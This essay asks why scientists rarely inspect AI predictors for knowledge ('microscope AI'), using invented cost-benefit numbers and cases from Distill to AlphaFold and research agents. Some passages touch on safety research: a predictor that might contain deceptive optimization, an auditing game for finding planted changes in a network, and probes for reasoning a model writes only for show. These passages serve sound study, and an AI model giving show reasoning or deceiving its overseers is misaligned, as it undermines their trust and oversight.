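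Supporters of the tools explanation can point to the first of these findings, since effort and time are part of C, the cost of trying, and supporters of the rewards explanation can point to the second. The two findings are compatible. A researcher who expects to get back less than her work is worth will say, truthfully, that an explanation takes too much effort. If a funder then pays her enough to make up the difference, she will do it, although it takes as much effort as before. When surveyed about why they don't do something, people tend to mention effort and time, because they experience these directly and may never have thought about the missing payment.

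The competitiveness explanation can't be ruled out either, because people also need rewards to do things that are of little use to them. Weather forecasters can find and explain a model's faults without looking inside the network. They can compare every forecast with the weather that follows. When two early AI models, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, predicted tropical cyclone Freddy, they got its location right but its peak pressure wrong, and forecasters could explain the error from the way such models are trained. ECMWF also tests its own AI model, AIFS, with some observations missing, as they would be if a satellite failed.

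Some geoscientists did use the older methods for discovery. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) cites work from 2020 and 2021 in which explainable AI helped researchers learn new science. At about the same time, *Towards implementing artificial intelligence post-processing in weather and climate* described how funding agencies' growing interest in explainable AI was speeding up research. Scientists had started this work before the funders joined in, and the money seems to have increased it, as we would expect if a few people had always found it worthwhile and many others nearly did.

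### A journal that tried to change the rewards

Distill, the journal that Olah helped to found, was an attempt to test the rewards explanation. It launched in March 2017, and Nielsen (2017), in *Distill*, described the ideal article as an interactive medium in which readers could work directly with machine-learning models. A year later, the editors wrote that they believed the journal served researchers mainly by making unconventional kinds of research legitimate (Distill, 2018). They reasoned that if a real journal published an explanation or a visualization, researchers could list it like any other paper and get academic credit for it.

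In July 2021 Distill's editors suspended the journal and wrote in Distill (2021) that they no longer believed this theory. In their view, open-minded institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared, and publication in Distill did not make conservative ones pay more attention. They also thought the main obstacles for authors were the effort required and the need for both scientific and design skills, a combination few people have. Olah, one of the four people who drafted the announcement, had previously put much of the blame on academic credit.

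Distill's failure is weaker evidence for the tools explanation, or even for the importance of effort, than it first appears, because Distill never managed to change the rewards by much. Its editors say that conservative institutions were not persuaded, and those are where a young researcher would most need the credit. The effort they describe also went mostly into writing, because an interactive article with polished diagrams takes a long time to produce even after the research is finished.

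The journal also struggled to reward its own editors. People evidently valued Distill, and Olah and his colleagues were proud of it, but its editors were unpaid volunteers with other jobs. They often spent 50 hours or more improving one of the early submissions, about as much work as writing a short article themselves. Making them co-authors would have rewarded that work, but it would also have given them a stake in papers they were supposed to judge. Several of them burned out. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) also attributes the closure largely to burnout and notes that no successor had appeared.

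### When somebody requires an explanation

Prima Mente had a more concrete reason to look inside its Alzheimer's model. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* explains that the model was already accurate, but the company could not tell which of thousands of possible signals in the blood the model was using. Prima Mente had to choose a few to test in its laboratory before it could move towards approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. It also wanted targets for new treatments and ideas for improving the model. Goodfire's researchers joined the team as it finished training the model, so inspection began with almost no delay.

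Prima Mente had the tools, a commercial motive and a regulator to satisfy, so timing alone can't show whether new tools or new rewards led it to inspect its model. Once a company has to name the markers its test relies on, an explanation becomes part of what it sells. This raises U in the inequality, because the prediction is worth less without the explanation. DeepMind had no such requirement in 2021, since biologists could check a predicted structure against an experiment and use it without knowing how the model had produced it.

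The source is a page that Goodfire wrote to attract customers. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, makes a similar point in the company's announcement of a project with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. He says that many clinical uses of generative AI remain blocked because the models are disconnected from real-world understanding. The Mayo Clinic has a financial interest in the technology. Still, the rewards explanation predicts customers like Prima Mente, which inspects its model early because it needs the result.

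Prima Mente's needs were also modest. A laboratory can measure the length of DNA fragments without knowing why the disease changes it. This kind of regulatory demand may therefore lead companies to extract a short list of measurements and stop well before they reach a theory of the disease.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has recently introduced a different requirement, that authors show they understand their own papers. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers of the 2027 conference write that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding the problems or why they matter. Under the *Author Video Instructions*, every submission needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author presents the work. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but a person must give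 the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

The rule changes the rewards, because an author who can't explain a proof may now get no credit for it. It also takes reviewers little time. STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions. At 25 minutes each, the videos would run for about 690 hours, or 7 hours for each of the 99 programme committee members if they shared the viewing equally. The rule doesn't seem to have deterred many people. The two previous conferences had about 800 submissions each, and the organisers had expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time.

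Nobody knows yet whether the rule works. STOC will announce its decisions in February 2027 and won't publish the videos, so outsiders will find it hard to judge how well the authors understood their papers. The rule would also be hard to copy for scientific predictors. A mathematician can study an AI-written proof until she understands it, because every step is on the page. If a biology journal required the developers of a new predictor to explain what it had learned about cells, most of them could only describe how they had trained it. To say more, they would have to inspect the model, and they might find nothing worth reporting. Authors can gain the understanding STOC requires with a few weeks of study, but a journal that required more than inspection tools could reveal would mostly receive vague answers.

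### Explanations that came late or never came

Medicine has a much longer history of using treatments before anyone understands how they work. Some scholars call this "intellectual debt" because people benefit first and still owe the explanation. The usual example is aspirin, which Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at the German company Bayer, made in pure form in 1897.

Aspirin's effects went largely unexplained for 74 years, until the British pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that the drug stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain, fever and inflammation. In 1995 crystallographers added a detailed picture of how aspirin blocks the enzyme that makes them. Some accounts date the explanation to this later work, which would make the gap 98 years, but Vane had already provided most of it.

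Money alone could not have produced Vane's result in 1920, because chemists worked out the structures of prostaglandins only in the early 1960s. Vane also needed to detect tiny amounts of them, which he did by measuring how strongly they made strips of animal tissue contract. He had used this technique for other purposes before he studied aspirin. The tools explanation fits this history well, because the technique and the background knowledge came from other research, and once they existed, one scientist could solve the problem quickly.

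The explanation also turned out to be far more useful than anyone could have guessed beforehand. It helped doctors understand why a small daily dose of aspirin prevents blood clots, and it led drug companies to painkillers that target one form of the enzyme. A Bayer manager in 1920 could reasonably have thought that explaining a drug that already sold well would waste money. People who now see little to gain from inspecting a predictor could be making the same mistake. However, aspirin is a famous example partly because its explanation proved so useful, and explanations that led nowhere are rarely written about.

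Some drugs are still unexplained, and the reasons differ. Modafinil keeps people awake, but according to its label, nobody knows how. The FDA approves a drug if it is safe and effective, whether or not anyone can explain how it works, so the manufacturer has little to gain from finding out. The problem here seems to be a lack of reward. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still disagree about how they cause unconsciousness. Whoever solved that problem would be famous, and many good researchers have tried, but the question is hard and they may lack the right tools.

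A trained model is much easier to experiment on than a patient. Researchers can copy it, run it a million times and change any number inside it. But models go out of date. The aspirin Vane studied in 1971 was the same molecule Hoffmann had made, so Vane could take as long as he needed. DeepMind introduced AlphaFold 3 only three years after publishing AlphaFold 2, and a researcher who spends five years explaining a predictor may find that most biologists have stopped using it. Anything she has learned about proteins will still be true, but her findings about how that particular model works may no longer be useful.

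## What each explanation implies for microscope AI as tools improve

Predictive models soon go out of date, so researchers need tools for inspecting them quickly and with few resources. If researchers get such tools, whether inspection becomes more common depends on why it was rare before.

In an invented example, an attempt with the old tools has a 1 in 10 chance of producing a finding and costs 1. With the new tools, the chance is 3 in 10 and the cost is 0.2. The inspector's expected return is s × q × U − C, where s is her share of the finding's value, q is the chance of a finding, U is the finding's value, and C is the cost of the attempt. The field's expected gain is q × U − C because it includes the finding's whole value.

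| Main obstacle (all numbers invented) | Value of a finding (U) | Inspector's share (s) | Her return, old tools | Her return, new tools | Field's gain, new tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor tools | 10 | 0.3 | −0.70 | +0.70 | +2.80 |
| Low value of understanding | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.99 | −0.16 | −0.05 |
| Low rewards | 10 | 0.02 | −0.98 | −0.14 | +2.80 |

If poor tools were the obstacle, better tools turn the inspector's loss of 0.7 per attempt into a gain of 0.7, and inspection spreads without any change by journals or funders. If understanding is worth little, or if rewards are low, she still loses by trying. In both of the latter cases, an outside observer would see good tools that hardly anyone uses.

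But a funder should respond differently to the two explanations. If rewards are low, a grant of 0.15 per attempt turns the scientist's loss into a small profit, and the field gains 2.8. Journals and universities could also make the attempt profitable for her by raising her share of the value from 2 percent to 7 percent. If understanding is worth little, a grant of 0.16 would persuade her to try, but the field would spend 0.2 on work worth 0.15. The funder would do better to pay for more accurate predictors.

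Grants can also come too early. With the old tools, an attempt cost 1 and had an expected value of 0.1 × 10 = 1. On these numbers, a 2021 grant programme for inspecting AlphaFold 2 would have brought the field no net gain on average, even if low rewards are the main obstacle now.

Much better tools can make up for low rewards. If the cost of inspection falls again, to 0.05, the badly rewarded inspector gains 0.01 and has a slight reason to inspect. The inspector whose findings are worth only 0.5 loses just 0.005. Once the cost is close to zero, people will probably inspect whatever held them back before, and their behavior will no longer show which explanation was right.

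All this assumes that the predictor has learned something worth finding. If it hasn't, better tools won't help, and researchers will need to train new models.

### What microscope AI would also need

Knowledge extraction can become more common while people keep using the predictor. EVEE, a free resource from Goodfire's work with the Mayo Clinic, is an early example. According to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*, it uses Evo 2's internal representations to offer predictions and possible mechanisms for 4.2 million variants in ClinVar, a public database of human genetic variants.

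A developer who chooses microscope AI, by contrast, gives up the income from AI that acts. Call that income A. Inspection then has to meet a harder condition:

s × q × U − C > A

If A is 5 (another invented number), the best return in the table, 0.7, is far too small for giving up agents to make commercial sense. Perfect tools that cost nothing would raise it only to 0.3 × 1 × 10 = 3, so the developer would need a larger share of each finding's value or more valuable findings.

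Better tools may also raise A. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah valued interpretability most as a way to catch faults before a model's release, which gives developers a second try. His team measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher alters a network, for instance so that it labels pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles, and another has to work out the change using only interpretability tools. A company whose tools pass such tests can release agents with more confidence. Olah also accepted that interpretability research would probably speed up AI progress in general. The tools that would improve microscope AI therefore also make agents safer and more useful, and so harder to give up.

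Better tools help with the safety requirements of microscope AI. Hubinger's version depends on tools that can detect whether a predictor has begun to search for plans. He mentions an argument by the safety researcher Paul Christiano that a perfect predictor might contain deceptive optimization, though the argument relies on a computation that no real computer could carry out. It is unknown whether real predictors would develop anything similar, and a developer would have to look inside a model to find out.

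Olah saw two ways people might come to do without agents anyway. One is for the machine-learning field to change its priorities. He wanted a large part of the field to study what models do, for example by cataloguing the circuits that recur in different networks. The researchers would include machine-learning researchers who had changed direction, as well as neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already know how to study circuits and would find it much easier to experiment on a network than on an animal.

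A realigned field would raise s, the inspector's share, and might also lower A. Olah compared machine learning to building bridges. Someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood may see no danger in building a bigger one the same way. Once she has watched an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, she will notice when nobody has analysed the next one. Similarly, if understanding models at least partly became normal, customers and regulators might refuse agents that nobody understood. So far, people have accepted agents quickly. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), coding agents changed how software engineers work in barely a year.

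The other route depends on the leading coalition of AI developers having very good tools and a strong lead. If doing without agents loses it a year's progress, a coalition that was three years ahead of its rivals is still two years ahead, but one that was only six months ahead falls behind. Even a long lead would only give the coalition time to make agents safe or to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Better tools don't provide the lead, which would have to come from an agreement among developers or from one group pulling far ahead of the rest.

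### Asking instead of inspecting

Since Olah and Hubinger set out these ideas, it has become possible for scientists to ask an AI agent for an explanation instead of inspecting a model. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before they had published the answer, he described the problem to Co-Scientist, an agent from Google DeepMind. Within two days it returned five ranked hypotheses. The first matched his team's finding that the superbugs acquire tails from viruses and use them to move between host species.

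Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver. He picked two candidates and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of his drugs helped, while two of the agent's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are a tiny sample, and Google DeepMind, which makes Co-Scientist, chose both of these examples. Still, the agent stated its hypotheses in words, so nobody had to look inside a network to get them.

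Agents also write proofs. In February 2026, Google DeepMind's Aletheia solved six of ten unpublished research problems in mathematics within a week. Mathematicians can learn from reading such proofs, although some complain that AI-written proofs are too long and hard to follow.

Many scientists already ask AI for ideas. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. When these scientists were exploring new directions, they often asked ChatGPT to suggest what to investigate.

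This lowers U, because a finding from inspection is worth only what it adds to the answers people can already get by asking. Suppose a finding is worth 10 and asking provides 8 of that. U falls to 2, and an inspector who was gaining 0.7 with the new tools now loses 0.02. The competitiveness explanation could therefore become true of a field where it was false.

Scientists can ask a model what it has learned only if it can answer in words. Cai and colleagues point out that an agent interpreting biological data draws on its language model's knowledge, which is limited to what people have documented. Evo 2 and Geneformer learn directly from genomes and cells, so they may have picked up patterns that nobody has written about. But biologists can't ask them about those patterns because, as Goodfire explains, a genomics model works with DNA sequences, not human language.

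Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found that scientists use language models for general analysis, coding and writing, and specialised models for predictions and simulations. Agents are therefore unlikely to make specialised models obsolete soon, and inspection has the least competition as a way to get at the knowledge in those models.

Even there, an agent could study a model from the outside, for example by giving Evo 2 thousands of slightly altered sequences and describing how the predictions change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, reports that agents can investigate models by their behaviour alone, and that current tools for reading a model's internals haven't given such agents clear gains. This may not apply to biology, because an agent can learn a lot about a chatbot by talking to it but can't talk to a model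 of DNA.

Researchers can also inspect a model to check whether the reasons it gives are its real ones. Google DeepMind wants scientific agents to show their reasoning, but a model can write a plausible argument that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, published in March 2026, used probes to look for reasoning written only for show.

For much of science, what happened inside the network hardly matters, because a proof is right or wrong regardless and a laboratory can test a hypothesis without knowing where it came from. Checking inside the network is useful when people have to rely on an AI's reasons before anyone can test its answer, as when a doctor uses an AI's explanation to choose between two treatments.

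### Agents that do the inspecting

People may not be able to understand everything a model has learned, even with excellent tools. Olah thought that a network's concepts become clearer as models approach roughly human ability, then increasingly alien as models surpass it. He supported the first part by pointing out that InceptionV1, an image classifier, was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker one, but he was guessing about the second. If he was right, a microscope would be hardest to use on the models that have learned the most that people don't know. Hubinger suspected that the problem was people inspecting models without help, and that they might keep up if AI assisted them.

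AI agents could provide that help. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) tested ten of them on Gemma-2-9B-IT, a language model that already had sparse autoencoders. Each agent received a concept, such as Portuguese text, and had to find the feature, out of 131,072, that best represented the concept. The agent wrote its own test passages, saw which features they activated, and revised the passages until it was ready to choose. An English passage about Portuguese is a good test because it rules out features that respond to the topic instead of the language.

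The group compared each choice with one made by human experts. On selectivity, which measures how well a feature separates passages that express the concept from those that don't, the best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 and the experts scored 98.9. The group also strengthened each feature while the model was writing and measured how much more the text expressed the concept. On this test, the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts scored 57.8. Overall, the leading agent, Kimi K3, scored 65.8 and the experts scored 85.6.

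The agents were good at finding a feature that correlates with a concept, but much worse at finding one that affects what the model writes. They also often misread their own measurements. The comparison with experts is slightly unfair to the agents, because some of the experts' features came from public presets for steering the model.

A bigger limitation for science is that these agents were told what to look for. A biologist who hopes to learn something new from Evo 2 has no concept to give them. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that picks candidate features from scratch and repeatedly refines its explanation of each, but it works on language models. In a biology trial described in *You and Your Research Agent*, Goodfire gave its agent, Scribe, access to Evo 2, a sparse autoencoder and the genome of the bacterium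 *E. coli*. Goodfire asked it to find interesting features, but still specified that they should relate to known biological concepts.

Somebody also has to check what the agents propose. Jedryszek and Crook turned a language model's descriptions of Boltz-1 features into testable predictions by hand, though they would like to automate that step too. For features that activate only in particular settings, such as where a protein binds zinc, the claims about biological context held up in 9 out of 10 cases. For features that respond more broadly to one amino acid, they held up in 2 out of 6. The numbers are small, but the language model's better results on the more specific features are encouraging, because those features are probably more useful to biologists.

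The cost of inspection is already falling. Goodfire sells a research agent called Silico for $1,000 a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. That is far less than the salary of someone who knows both machine learning and biology, and such salaries make up much of C. Agents should also get better at inspection as models improve in general. In Tan and colleagues' test, the agents' ranking correlated at 0.8 with their ranking on a broad measure of model ability.

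This help also weakens the case for microscope AI, because people who need agents to read the microscope haven't avoided building agents. Restricting these agents to inspection and checking their reports against experiments is safer than letting them act freely, but the proposal's original attraction was that nobody would need them. The test also provides no evidence that any developer has the long lead Olah's coalition would require. The top three agents, one from Moonshot AI and two from Anthropic, finished within a point of each other. However, this is only one narrow test, and companies may have stronger unreleased models.

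### More ideas than laboratories can test

Easier inspection of models would produce more hypotheses, and many scientists already have more than they can test. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, and about 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Hall cautions in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the survey recruited through online panels, which may have overrepresented frequent AI users. The study also didn't examine the quality of the hypotheses, Codreanu told Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, though he suspects that many are worth considering.

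Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science* (a different work from the survey, despite the title), offer a simple model of the problem. They treat scientific productivity as the product of four terms:

productivity = questions × ideas × experimental design × testing

In this model, doubling the productivity of ideas always doubles output, but if testing is slow, output is small and doubling it adds little. A laboratory that already has a full queue of hypotheses to test may gain nothing. Suppose it can test 50 hypotheses a year, and 5 percent of them are right. It averages 2.5 discoveries a year, and another 50 equally good hypotheses won't change that.

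Inspection helps such a laboratory only if it produces better hypotheses than those already waiting, or helps scientists choose among them. If 10 percent of the hypotheses from inspection are right and the laboratory tests the hypotheses from inspection first, it makes 5 discoveries a year. EVEE's possible mechanisms for 4.2 million genetic variants are useful under the same condition, because no laboratory will ever test more than a small fraction of them.

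We should therefore expect inspection to spread first where testing is easy. Codreanu points out that researchers in computational fields can do the whole cycle of proposing and testing ideas on a computer. For example, the researchers who turned networks into equations for rogue waves and monsoon rain could test the equations on data they had held back. Testing a new claim about a protein, however, usually requires an experiment. James Zou, who applied sparse autoencoders to ESM-2 with Simon, told Hall that the experiments laboratories can automate so far are mostly in chemistry, and only some of those, and that work with animals is much harder.

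Google DeepMind urges governments to invest in experimental facilities and automated laboratories. It has an interest in this, because its agents supply hypotheses to test. But if U is low because testing is slow, more laboratory time would help knowledge extraction more than another improvement in sparse autoencoders.

Slow testing also lowers A, because agents gain little from deciding quickly when they have to wait for experiments. Microscope AI therefore probably has its best chance in fields where experiments limit the speed of research. It would lose that advantage if agents could design and run the experiments without people.

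### Signs to watch

If models keep getting easier to inspect while journals and funders change little, the next few years will test the three explanations fairly well. Someone could list the most widely used predictors released in 2026 and count how many of them working biologists, chemists or meteorologists had inspected by 2029, leaving out papers whose main purpose was to introduce a tool. A sharp rise in inspections without new grants or prizes would support the tools explanation, especially if it came first for the kinds of model that agents such as Silico handle well.

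The clearest sign that the competitiveness explanation is right would be if drug companies tried a good inspection tool, stopped using it, and also cut their laboratory research into how diseases work.

A laboratory could also test equal numbers of hypotheses generated by inspecting a model, asking an agent and using a simple statistical method, without telling the experimenters the source of each one. If the hypotheses from inspection were confirmed no more often than the others, scientists would have little reason to inspect models for hypotheses.

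The second Genesis Mission competition would be a good test of the rewards explanation if the Department of Energy asked for inspection in some topics and not in others. It would also help to know who inspects models. About half of the scientists in Codreanu's survey said AI encourages safer, more incremental projects in their own research, and inspecting a model is risky. If PhD students and postdocs avoid it even as it gets easier, career concerns are probably still discouraging them.

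None of this would show that microscope AI was replacing agents. Evidence of that would be a developer choosing to sell what people had learned from studying a model when it could sell an agent, or the leading developers agreeing to hold their agents back while they studied what their predictors had learned. A weaker sign would be customers paying extra for a person to make the decisions, as Hubinger thought some might.
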